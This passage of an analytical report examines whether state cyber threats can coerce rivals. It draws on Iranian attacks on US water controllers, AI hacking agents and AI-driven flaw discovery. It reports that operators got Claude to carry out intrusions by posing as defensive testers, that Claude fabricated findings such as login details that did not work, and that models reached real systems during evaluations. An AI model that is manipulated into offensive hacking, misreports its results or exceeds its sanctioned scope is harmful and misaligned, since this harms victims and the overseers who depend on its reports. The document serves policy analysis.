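It is less clear whether the US government has formally blamed Iran for the July attacks. OPB's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) reports that it had not done so as of 12 August. The Next Web cites a CNBC report that three agencies blamed Iran, but CNBC may have been referring to the earlier advisory. President Trump doubted that Iran was involved and blamed the Minnesota authorities. The Jerusalem Post reported that in November the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said Iran had targeted American infrastructure with cyberattacks since the war began. His statement is firmer but does not single out the July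 attacks.

CyberAv3ngers, a group with ties to the Revolutionary Guards, claimed the July attacks. Such claims are weak evidence by themselves, and false ones make a group's true claims easier to dismiss. In September a group calling itself APT IRAN, which the FBI, CISA and other agencies list as another name for CyberAv3ngers, said it had cut off AT&T's phone service in four Texas cities. AT&T found no evidence of this and suspected an attempted cable theft, according to *What We Actually Know About Iranian Cyber Activity Against U.S. Targets*.

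The August case is the weakest of those that may be genuine. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), published by the NSA, CISA and other agencies on 19 August, warned that hackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as ordinary monitoring tools, against controllers made by the German company Siemens. The agencies thought the hackers were studying their targets to disrupt them later, but did not name a country. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI analyst, suspected that it was the same Iranian activity, but anyone able to prompt an AI system and search for exposed devices could have been responsible.

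### Warned, and still open

CyberAv3ngers began a similar campaign in November 2023 against Israeli-made controllers in water systems and other American infrastructure. The group compromised at least 75 devices and replaced their control programs with malicious code. According to the FBI, CISA and other agencies, that code "continues to be observed to date", more than two and a half years later. The agencies do not say how many devices still have it, but some owners evidently failed to clean up equipment that hackers had already broken into, which is a much more serious lapse than ignoring a general warning.

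Figures on how many controllers stayed exposed are incomplete. In April 2026 the security firm Censys counted 5,219 internet-exposed devices made by Rockwell, about 3,900 of them in the United States, according to Tech & Business. This count cannot be compared with the 75 devices of 2023, which came from a different maker and were only the ones that hackers had reached. No similar count from after July 2026 seems to be public, so nobody outside the government can tell how many owners acted once the attacks were in the news.

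The agencies' update of 22 July came four days before the Minnesota attacks, too late to fairly test how a small town would respond. But the April warning had given owners nearly sixteen weeks' notice.

So many devices stayed open partly because owners had no simple fix to install. Smart Industry's *U.S. agencies report cybercriminals used AI-generated code to crack Siemens PLCs* reports that, according to Siemens, the August advisory described no new vulnerabilities, only new ways to exploit devices that their owners had set up or run insecurely. Tenable's *Frequently asked questions about the active threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* explains that there is no single patch because there is no single flaw. An owner has to take the controller off the internet, separate it from the office network and tighten access to it.

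Some owners do not know that their controllers are exposed. The NSA, CISA and other agencies warn that contractors may have remote access to controllers without the owner realising that this creates a risk. A modem at a distant pump station is particularly easy to overlook because its traffic may not pass through the utility's office firewall. Updating old equipment is also risky. The agencies advise owners to test updates before installing them and to check that they work with other companies' products, but a town with no spare controller must interrupt its pumps to do this.

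The United States has about 152,000 public water systems, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*. Axios' *Cyberattacks expose U.S. water vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that many of the smaller ones lack the staff and money to improve their defences. An internet connection also saves them labour, since one operator can check a dozen sites without driving to each. The utility would bear the cost of disconnecting, while everyone else would get much of the benefit of a country that is harder to threaten. In Britain, the government had less chance to intervene because the power plant was so small that its operator was not legally required to report cyber activity, according to IET.

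Publicity also did the hackers little harm. The April advisory listed eight internet addresses that they had used to reach controllers. The July update added thirteen, seven of which the hackers had begun using in May or later. They worked from rented servers, so they could presumably replace a published address quickly, much as Volt Typhoon replaced its routers.

The utilities did limit the damage in other ways. In CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, Nikita Shah credits Minnesota and other states with switching quickly to manual controls and backup water. As in Ukraine, a target that doesn't fix a weakness can still reduce the harm an attacker can do with it.

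### Easy to repeat, hard to aim

At least two of the dilemma's four conditions fail here. The threat does not depend on access to a particular controller, because almost any exposed one will do and the attacker can easily replace one it loses. The target could close the access, but much of it stays open.

Suppose all the exposed controllers count as one source of access in Axelrod and Iliev's model, with a 90 per cent chance of lasting another year if the hackers leave it alone and an 85 per cent chance if they use it. With the stakes from the earlier example, a state would need a gain of only about 0.4 to justify showing this access, compared with 2.7 for access that would last if unused but that the target would remove once it knew. Under the model, a state should also use such access at once, even in quiet years, and Iranian hackers have used theirs repeatedly.

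After July, American officials had no good reason to doubt that hackers could do this again. But the threat is small. If securing each of the 3,900 exposed Rockwell controllers cost $20,000, the total would be about $80 million. By Libicki's argument, a threat against them is worth no more than that in the long run, and the United States would not change its wartime policy to save $80 million. Including other manufacturers' devices would raise the total, but probably not by enough to change the conclusion.

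The harm may not always be so limited. At one American victim, the hackers loaded a program that left the equipment running but overrode the instructions that kept it within safe limits. In other cases they disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns. Small Wars Journal notes that analysts disagree about whether the effects in July were mild because Iran held back to send a message or because it could do no more. The tampering with safety systems suggests that the hackers were at least interested in doing more harm.

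The hackers also had little control over whom they hurt. Searching for exposed controllers turns up whatever careless owners have left online, which is more likely to be a small town's pumps than a naval base's. Of the 55 attacks in the CSIS count, 36 were in Minnesota. Small Wars Journal suggests the hackers may have chosen the state for political reasons, because it mattered in the 2026 elections and Trump often blames its Democratic government. Another possible explanation is that many towns there used the same contractor or the same kind of modem. The count also draws on press reports, which may have covered Minnesota more thoroughly than other states.

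### What Iran asked for, and what changed

CyberAv3ngers said the July attacks were a warning to the United States to back down and retaliation for strikes on Iranian infrastructure and on Minab, where an American strike had hit a school. The warning came closer to a demand than anything Russia said about its blackouts in Ukraine, but the group set no deadline and did not say what backing down would involve. Iran's government is not known to have made any demand of its own in connection with the attacks.

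Iran's government may not even have ordered the attacks. Shah thinks that the war had left Iran's leadership divided and short of working communications, and that middle-ranking operators, or a faction hoping to spoil negotiations with Washington, could have acted alone. That would seriously weaken a threat, because a target has little reason to make concessions to a government that cannot call off its hackers. AI-generated scripts could add to the problem by letting more groups attack the same controllers, in which case satisfying one group would do little to protect the target.

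There is no sign that the attacks changed American policy towards Iran. The fighting stopped for more than a month that summer, but the two countries were also negotiating, so the pause is weak evidence that hacking had any effect. The pause ended when American forces struck two missile launchers on Iran's Larak Island, according to Financial News (2026). The Irish Times (2026) links the power plant attack to Britain's decision to let the United States fly "defensive" operations from its bases, but nobody has reported a public demand that Britain reverse the decision, or any move by Britain to reverse it.

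Shah suggests that Trump may have blamed Minnesota on purpose, to avoid having to treat the attacks as an escalation while talks continued. If so, a target can weaken a threat by not admitting who made it, at least when the damage is slight.

Defensive policy did change. CISA published new guidance on taking equipment off the internet, as Kovacs reported in August, and support grew for stricter oversight and more funding of utilities, according to Jones's *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (2026). The British government briefed energy company chiefs, as Reuters reported, and says it is updating its cybersecurity rules. The attempts reported in September may have failed because some owners had already disconnected their equipment, or only because power and phone companies were better defended to begin with. If the repairs do spread, the dilemma will apply to Iran after all, several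 years late. In November, officials were still telling Congress that Iran-linked hackers were increasingly targeting American infrastructure, according to i24NEWS's *US warns Iranian plots pose growing threat at home and abroad* (2026).

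## AI hacking agents: does cheaper access change the dilemma?

Iranian hackers could attack openly in 2026 because exposed controllers were easy to find, and if they lost access to one they could easily find another. AI may let attackers act as openly against better-protected networks. An *AI hacking agent* is an AI system that plans and carries out a multi-step intrusion with little human direction. If agents make hidden access easy to gain, a state could show a rival one foothold, lose it, and soon have another.

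### Thirty targets in 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American maker of the AI model Claude, noticed that someone was using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group in its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

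The operators chose the targets and got Claude to help by posing as a security firm doing defensive testing. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The operators intervened mainly to approve important steps, such as moving from scouting a network to breaking into it. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

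Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. If that means about five, the success rate was roughly one in six. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting login details that did not work. The operators had to check its findings, which reduced the labour they saved.

The campaign was espionage and involved no threats, but false reports would be a bigger problem for coercion than for spying. A false report wastes a spy's time, whereas a government that bases a threat on one is bluffing without knowing it. Models have improved a lot since 2025, so the error rate has probably fallen. A cautious government would still want people to check its access before relying on it in a crisis.

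### The Zero Energy test

The best public evidence of that improvement comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI models. It uses *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into by itself. The institute reported that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a 32-step range called The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The range was a small, weakly defended network, and its designers had planted a way in.

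The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy, the network of an imaginary company that does sensitive commercial research. This network had stronger defences and no planted attack route. On 1 December the AI Security Institute announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into it in every completed run, without human help. The times and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

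| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

At the median price for GPT-6.2 Astra, the computing for 200 such intrusions would cost less than $34,000. That figure excludes relay machines, staff, and the work of keeping access once the agent has it.

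Several features of the test also made the models' task easier than a real operation. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally restrict the models. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the network had automated security controls but no security team monitoring it and responding. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than the designers intended, so they began roughly where an intruder with an existing foothold would. However, the models had no login details or internet access.

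All twelve runs succeeded, which is unlikely to be luck. Because they all targeted the same network, they are strong evidence about Zero Energy, but less so about other systems. The institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because passing the test does not show the limit of a model's ability.

Tests on a wider range of targets gave more mixed results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security evaluator Irregular, reports on tests in which models tried to find new flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, all well above GPT-5.6 Sol's scores. Neither model solved any in the top category. GPT-6 Astra also solved 20 of 22 narrower challenges at least once. Some of these involved evading detection, which matters because a foothold has to stay hidden, but all 22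 were well-defined tasks that did not require hiding in a live network for months.

### Why agents might change little

*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a March 2026 report by Ee, Rosen and colleagues for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, considers what states would do with agents better than these. It covers systems that could replace tens of experienced hackers working for several months on a budget of at least a million dollars. Ee and colleagues expect such agents to change some uses of hacking much more than others.

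| Use of hacking | Change that Ee and colleagues expect |
|---|---|
| Damaging a rival's systems | Much more achievable, and on a larger scale |
| Spying | More of it, with a higher success rate |
| Coercion and signalling | Limited change |

Ee and colleagues argue that AI agents leave the secrecy-signalling dilemma in place, though they accept that agents could make attacks severe enough to alter a government's behaviour. A state could prepare footholds across a whole sector of a rival's economy, such as finance, and then attack them all at once. But proving that the footholds exist would probably make them useless, and might also expose the flaws and tradecraft the agents rely on. Even a target that believed in the capability might doubt that the sender would use it, because the conflict could escalate or the damage could spread back to the sender. They conclude that conventional and nuclear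 weapons will probably remain better for coercion.

This prediction helps to separate two explanations for the poor record of cyber threats. If the threats failed because the harm was too small, agents that can do much more harm should make them work better, but if they failed because nobody could prove them safely, more harm should make little difference. Ee and colleagues accept that cyber operations have often done too little harm to change a government's behaviour, and cite Valeriano and Jensen's 4 per cent figure for concessions as evidence, but they think the secrecy problem matters more. The operations behind that figure long predate agents and most did little damage, so they cannot show what would happen if the damage were large.

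Agents may not increase physical damage as much as digital damage. Many industrial plants have mechanical safety devices, such as pressure relief valves, that no hacker can override. Ee and colleagues also point out that planning physical destruction takes engineering knowledge and sometimes experiments with real equipment, as when Stuxnet's makers practised on centrifuges.

### When footholds become expendable

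In the same chapter, Ee and colleagues make a prediction that fits poorly with "limited change". They expect agents to make access easier to gain and keep, so that states will seek more footholds and "treat them as more expendable when operations demand it". A state that can spare a foothold for an attack can also spare one for a threat. In the earlier example based on Axelrod and Iliev's model, the gain needed to justify showing access fell from 2.7 to 1.6 when access became easy to regain.

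Ee and colleagues call the secrecy problem structural. They are right that a target will usually close a foothold it has seen, but this hurts the state making the threat less if the foothold is easy to replace. They add that discovery stops an attacker from returning by similar means, because it reveals the flaw or method used. That assumes the owner then fixes the flaw, which many American water utilities had not done. Discovery also matters less if an AI agent can find a different way in.

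The larger effect may be that states can make a different kind of threat. A state with a few valuable footholds has to tell its rival, in effect, "we are inside your grid". With good agents, it could instead say "we can get into your grid whenever we like", and back this up by breaking in more than once.

Suppose a target has seen one intrusion and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the sender can get in at will and a 70 per cent chance that it was lucky. A sender with that ability would get in again within a month 90 per cent of the time, and a lucky one 20 per cent. If the sender shows a second foothold a month later, the target should raise its estimate to about 66 per cent, and after a third, to about 90 per cent. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why repetition is persuasive even when the target closes every foothold it sees. Few states could have mounted such a display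 when each foothold took many months to prepare. Volt Typhoon unintentionally gave the Americans similar evidence, because investigators kept finding new intrusions.

Easier access also makes attacks more attractive, because a state that can easily get back into a network loses less by attacking it. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, a state has reason to use its access sooner if it is more likely to keep that access afterwards. Ee and colleagues accordingly expect states to damage one another more regularly, within limits set by the fear of escalation. A state would threaten rather than attack mainly when it feared retaliation or wanted something that an attack could not get.

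Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang do expect threats of this kind to work. They propose that states deter one another from seeking a monopoly on advanced AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Ee and colleagues doubt this would work, again because the target could not easily check whether the state making the threat could carry it out.

### Test results as public proof

A state can also make its threats more credible by citing a published test, which can demonstrate an ability to break into networks without revealing where the state already has access. The United States has long been able to say that it is good at hacking, and it can now cite another government's tests of an American model.

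A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level of cyber capability by finding and exploiting new flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or by carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. The institute said its results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached this level, in particular because they met the second criterion.

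Foreign governments would have reason to take this seriously. Testers outside OpenAI evaluated the model, and a claim that any competent tester could contradict is harder to fake than a boast. The public version has safeguards that the tested version lacked, but Ee and colleagues expect AI companies to give their own governments versions without them, citing the Pentagon's agreements with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI.

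Such tests also weaken Libicki's distinction between being able to attack networks in general and being able to attack a particular one. If an agent could break into almost any unfamiliar network in a day, the target could judge the threat without knowing whether the sender was already in its grid.

Zero Energy is far from proving this about a power grid. It was an undefended office network, and getting from an office network to the machinery was a large part of the work in the Ukrainian attacks. There is some evidence that agents can handle control systems. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview also solved the AI Security Institute's industrial-control range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten tries. However, the institute has said that its ranges at that stage had no active defenders or defensive tools, and no penalty for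 setting off alerts. A model could therefore pass even if it set off alerts that could expose an intruder trying to stay in a rival's grid.

Suppose a foreign planner thinks the Americans would need three things to cause a serious blackout: an agent that can break into a hardened office network, the ability to do the same against an alert grid operator, and the ability to do lasting damage once inside. Before the test, the planner puts the chances at 50, 40 and 30 per cent, each assuming the Americans have the previous ones. The overall chance is 6 per cent. If the test raises the first figure to 90 per cent and doesn't change the others, the overall chance rises to about 11 per cent. The planner now has little doubt about the first requirement, but still has good reason to think the threat would fail.

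A more realistic test would be more convincing but also more useful to the target, since a detailed account of how a model got past a power grid's defences would show other operators what to fix. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, an article based on the report by Ee and colleagues, recommends keeping the procedures for such evaluations private or restricted to people with clearance. It warns that developers who train models to do well on the tests could speed up the capabilities the tests measure. Secret procedures would also leave a foreign government with less to check.

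Even a test that reveals no method can lead owners to improve their defences. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which reviewed Zero Energy's design, responded to the results by telling organisations to reassess their resilience. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had already been issuing patches at record rates since a joint warning about AI from the Five Eyes in June. Some of those patches may have closed footholds that nobody had shown or found. The sender cannot tell which footholds it has lost, and the loss is spread over many targets, so a public test still harms it much less than revealing a foothold would.

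The institute published the test results to inform defenders, not to send a message from one state to another, and attached no demand. A government could refer to them in a private warning, as Wang Lei may have done in Geneva with Volt Typhoon's exposure, but there is no public report that any government has.

### What one captured agent gives away

A state that uses one kind of agent for hundreds of intrusions may lose many of them together. In the 2025 campaign, for example, the hackers ran their operation through Claude, so Anthropic could trace the activity across their targets from its own records. Within ten days it had mapped the campaign, banned the accounts and told affected organisations. Thirty victims investigating separately would probably have taken far longer to realise they had the same intruder. The 2026 seizure of QScan and QTRouter likewise disrupted several groups at once.

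Banning the accounts did not necessarily end the access. Anthropic found signs that the group had handed some footholds to other teams for longer operations, and those teams could have continued without Claude.

A government could avoid an AI company's scrutiny by running a model on its own machines, but leaving agents inside its targets would create a different risk. Just Security describes "agentic implants", small AI models on a compromised system that make decisions there without outside guidance. Investigators can learn something about a human intruder's habits from that person's tools, but a captured implant might give them a working copy of the intruder, which they could run repeatedly in a laboratory to learn how it behaves. No such capture has been reported, so it is uncertain how much investigators would learn or how quickly they could use that knowledge to find other copies.

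Intrusions by agents could also have less in common with one another than those by human teams. Both Astra models built or repaired their own tools during the Zero Energy runs, and an agent that makes new tools for each target leaves fewer traces that defenders can match across intrusions. But copies of one model may tend to try the same routes into a network. If so, a defender with access to a similar model could run it on their own network and find those routes first.

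The size of this risk determines how much protection a state gets from having many footholds. Suppose there is a chance *c* that a captured agent exposes something all the others share, in which case the state loses everything. If that does not happen, the target's search finds each of the *n* remaining footholds with probability *d*. The chance that at least one survives is:

(1 − c) × (1 − dⁿ)

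With *c* at 30 per cent and *d* at 50 per cent, one remaining foothold has a 35 per cent chance of surviving. With five, the chance that at least one survives is about 68 per cent. With fifty it is about 70 per cent, and adding more cannot raise it above that. More footholds would still let the state do more damage if they survived. To raise the 70 per cent limit, though, it would have to use different models and methods for different targets, which would make access more expensive.

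### Cheap proof and doubtful resolve

When access is easier to get, demonstrating it also reveals less about a state's resolve. Neuman and Poznansky argued that a state shows it cares about a dispute by sacrificing an exploit that was hard to get. A state that gives up a foothold its AI agents can replace in a few days has sacrificed very little. The target may come to accept that the sender can attack but learn almost nothing about whether it will.

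In that respect, a contest between states with good agents would resemble the nuclear crises of the Cold War, when the main doubt was about resolve. But a leader who doubted an opponent's resolve in 1962 still had to fear even a small chance of war, because it could destroy whole cities, while a small chance of a blackout lasting a few days is much easier to accept.

A state could try to prove its resolve by giving up the choice of whether to attack. It might set its agents to attack automatically if the rival crossed some line, as some teams in the nuclear wargame planned to automate their launches. But the rival would have to believe that the instruction existed, and the most direct way to prove it would be to show the rival an agent that contained it. The rival could then remove that agent and look for others like it.

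The spread of agents also makes access a less distinctive sign of a powerful state. In November 2026 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency attributed the lower cost of these attacks largely to widely available hacking frameworks, used with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The attackers were exploiting known weaknesses, so the rise is not evidence that criminals can do what the Astra models did. But a utility that finds an AI-run intrusion now has more suspects to consider, and Ee and colleagues warn that agents could also imitate other groups' methods. A state can still prove that an intrusion was its own, but it cannot promise that the attacks will stop if the target gives way, because others have agents too.

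A state that threatens an attack may also be unable to promise that its own agents will stop. Martin reports that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. As with Iran's hackers, doubts about the state's control would weaken its threat. Ee and colleagues think the danger of losing control could lead the United States and China to avoid fully autonomous agents, or to use them only in low-risk operations. Either choice would also limit the use of these agents for threats.

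### Which conditions AI alters

AI most clearly weakens the condition that the sender cannot easily replace what it loses, one of the four under which showing a foothold destroys the threat. The need for skilled labour has limited such replacement. Just Security cites research by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, who found that Russian hacking in Ukraine became cruder within weeks of the 2022 invasion, as the hackers ran through the resources they had prepared. AI agents could have kept up the pace. They are likely to save the most labour in ordinary office networks, where their general skills carry over from one target to the next. They will save less where the sender needs to know how a particular plant works.

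AI also makes a threat less dependent on any particular access, if the target believes the sender can break in again on demand. The Zero Energy result is a reason to believe this about some networks, but it is little evidence about a power company that is expecting an attack.

It is less clear whether AI makes access harder to find and close. Just Security predicts that agents that keep changing their behaviour will be harder to detect than ordinary tools. Zero Energy did not test this, because nobody was looking for the intruder. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws.

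The remaining condition is that the target can close the access before the sender uses it. Here the speed of the two sides matters more than the skill of either. Suppose defenders take *m* days on average to remove an intruder, and the intruder's agents take *r* days to get back in. The intruder then has access for a share of the time equal to

m / (m + r)

If defenders take 30 days to remove an intruder, roughly as long as the investigators waited at Littleton, and the intruder needs one day to get back in, it has access about 97 per cent of the time. It could reveal a foothold at the start of a crisis and probably have another before the crisis ended. If defenders cut removal to one day, the intruder's access falls to 50 per cent of the time. If they take 30 days but rebuild the network so well that getting back in takes 60, it falls to 33 per cent.

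Estimating *r* would require measuring how long an agent takes to get back into a network whose owner has just found it, removed it and repaired the damage. No public test has measured that. GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours is not an estimate of *r*, because the model began with some access and nobody was trying to keep it out. Thesis9 reports that the institute's next version of Zero Energy will test models that start outside the network separately from those that start with a foothold, which will bring it a little closer to measuring *r*.

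## AI that finds software flaws: how long secret access lasts

Defenders can also use AI to look for flaws in their own software before an intruder finds them. This hurts states that hold exploits in reserve, because an exploit loses value once somebody else finds the flaw. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, faster discovery lowers P, the chance that access left unused will still work next year.

### How long flaws stayed secret before AI

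The usual baseline is a RAND study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), which examined more than 200 zero-days from 2002 to 2016. The flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average, and outsiders discovered only about 5.7 per cent of a typical stockpile within a year. A quarter of the flaws remained secret for less than a year and a half, and another quarter for more than nine and a half years, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*.

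The two main figures come from different calculations and don't quite match. If the risk were the same every year, an average life of 6.9 years would mean losing about 14 per cent of a stockpile annually. Either way, P was high, between 0.86 and 0.94.

All of RAND's data came from one anonymous group of researchers, some of whom had worked for governments. The sample is therefore a fair guide to what a state might collect, but it also reflects one group's skills and preferences. About 40 per cent of the flaws were still secret, according to Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017), though Motherboard puts the share at over half. Nobody knew how long those flaws would stay secret. The study could also count only discoveries that became public, so it would have missed any rival spy agency's discovery of the same flaw if the agency kept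 quiet.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found higher rates. They used records of flaws reported to software makers and counted how often different people had reported the same one. The overall rate was 12.7 per cent, ranging from 10.8 per cent for the Chrome browser to 21.9 per cent for Android phones.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the flaws people report are probably easier to find than those a skilled team saves for itself. Software companies also pay rewards for reported flaws, which attracts more searchers. More than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the original disclosure. This suggests people often search the same places at the same time. Searchers who use the same AI model might overlap even more.

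The timing model gives some idea of how much faster discovery would have to become to change a state's behaviour. In the earlier example, where a crisis comes one year in ten and access is usually lost once used, a state should save its access for a crisis as long as P is above about 0.63. At RAND's rates it should wait, and it should use its access at once only if it expects to lose more than a third of its flaws every year. No public study has repeated RAND's measurement for 2026, so it is unclear how close the current rate is to that threshold.

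### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) says the oldest had existed for 27 years without anyone reporting it. An intelligence agency could have been using some of these flaws for years, in which case Anthropic unknowingly took away its access.

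Other evidence points to fast change. On CyberGym, an academic test of finding software flaws, language models found under 20 per cent of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to a group of organisations so that they could repair important software before others had similar tools. The first members included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

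Anthropic also searched open-source software, which anyone can inspect and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the results, which stood as follows on 2 November:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
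| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had released fixes for about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. That share may somewhat understate their work, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check and some of those could be false alarms. But Anthropic does not count how many users have installed the patches.

People are the main limit on how quickly flaws are patched. In May, a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies repairing their own code moved faster, using another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

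The security company VulnCheck considers the programme a disappointment. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes and reports that curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. In *Glasswing*, a German analysis, Cornelißen (2026) traces the 217 figure to a narrower category in Anthropic's records and prefers the figure of 629. Cornelißen adds that neither number includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft found and quietly fixed in their own products. Anthropic, which sells the models, and VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, both have an interest in the dispute.

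Anthropic marked more than 1,600 findings as duplicates, which *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as repeats of Anthropic's own other findings. VulnCheck took them as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. If that were right, they would be the best available evidence that rediscovery has sped up and that flaws therefore stay secret for less time. Garrity (2026) offers better evidence, though only anecdotal, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, which says that several researchers now report the same AI-found flaw.

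VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and it treats this as a sign that the flaws matter little. But the count could also be low because careful states exploited flaws without anyone noticing, or because repairs came in time.

Most of this software runs on ordinary computers and servers, but Anthropic's list includes open62541, a library that industrial machines use to exchange data. The search therefore covers at least some code that a state might exploit to reach a power or water system.

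### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP, a programming language, runs an estimated 70 per cent of websites. The Next Web reported that PHP's maintainers learned in October 2026 of two critical flaws, which researchers had found in audits using OpenAI and Google models. Laracraft's *PHP2Shell*, a post on a small developer's blog, traces the faulty code to PHP 5.4, released in 2012. Anyone who found the flaws early could have had about 14 years of secret access to a large part of the web.

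The maintainers reserved identification numbers for the flaws on 12 October and scheduled the patches for 21 October. News of the flaws spread before the patches were due. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects comments from the time, including one writer's report that exploits had leaked. Some owners took their websites offline until they could install the patches.

Amazon then found that somebody had tried to exploit the flaws against one of its decoy servers on 17 October, as Poireault (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*. There are at least three possible explanations. The attacker may have learned of the flaws from the leak, found them independently, or had the exploit for a long time and used it while it still worked after hearing that a patch was coming. A state in that last position would have had little reason to hold back, just as Obama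 had little reason to save Stuxnet once the code was public. But a decoy holds nothing worth stealing, so the attempt looks more like somebody scanning widely than a state attacking a chosen target.

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attacks increased sharply after the patches came out and that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. By 28 October, the security company GreyNoise had recorded 209,276 attempts against its own sensors and could confirm that only two succeeded (*PHP2SHELL Activity 2026*, 2026). Some of those sensors were deliberately vulnerable, so patching cannot fully explain the failures. The exploit was probably difficult to get right.

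A few attackers did exploit PHP2Shell. Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that China-linked hackers had attacked targets in four countries, compromised 24 firewalls and entered a network with ties to the US government. This is consistent with SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, since a skilled group can exploit a flaw that most others cannot. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

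### Shorter secrets and slow repairs

AI therefore has two opposing effects on a stockpile of exploits. Faster discovery shortens the time that a flaw stays secret, but slow repair keeps it usable for longer once it is no longer secret.

Suppose a flaw used to stay secret for seven years, and the target then took three months to install a patch. AI cuts the secret period to one year, but so many flaws are reported that patching takes six months. The flaw is usable for a year and a half in total, down from seven and a quarter years. Anybody can exploit it for a third of that time, up from about 3 per cent. The state that found the flaw loses most of its advantage, while its less skilled rivals and ordinary criminals have twice as long to exploit it.

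A publicly known flaw is a poor basis for threatening a careful target, which can follow the published advice and install the patch. The Iranian attacks on water utilities that had not fixed known flaws suggest that such a threat may still work well enough against a careless target.

Keeping a flaw secret is worth less if someone else is likely to find it soon. By the logic of the timing model, this may lead to more attacks rather than more threats.

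A state can respond by finding flaws faster itself. Suppose it finds ten a year and loses a tenth of its stockpile annually, which gives it a steady stock of 100. If AI lets it find 40 a year but raises its losses to 40 per cent, the stock is still 100, but only 60 of today's exploits will work next year instead of 90. The state can then part with an exploit more easily, because it was likely to lose it soon anyway, but it also has to keep paying for the search. A state with less computing power or weaker models might lose exploits faster than it could replace them.

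### A patch does not remove an intruder

An intruder can keep access after the flaw that allowed it is fixed. When the owner of a website installed the PHP patch, new intruders could no longer enter that way, but anyone who had already entered could still be there. Laracraft warned its readers of this in its post. An intruder who has stolen a password or created a second way in no longer needs the original flaw, so the owner may have to change credentials or rebuild the network, as Littleton did.

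Faster patching could therefore encourage states to gain footholds early. Suppose a state expects to need access next year. It can save an exploit that has a 94 per cent chance of still working then, or use it now to plant a foothold that has an 80 per cent chance of surviving. With those odds it should save the exploit, but if AI cuts the exploit's chance to 60 per cent, it should plant the foothold. Planting also risks revealing the exploit to the target, but that matters less when the exploit is less likely to last.

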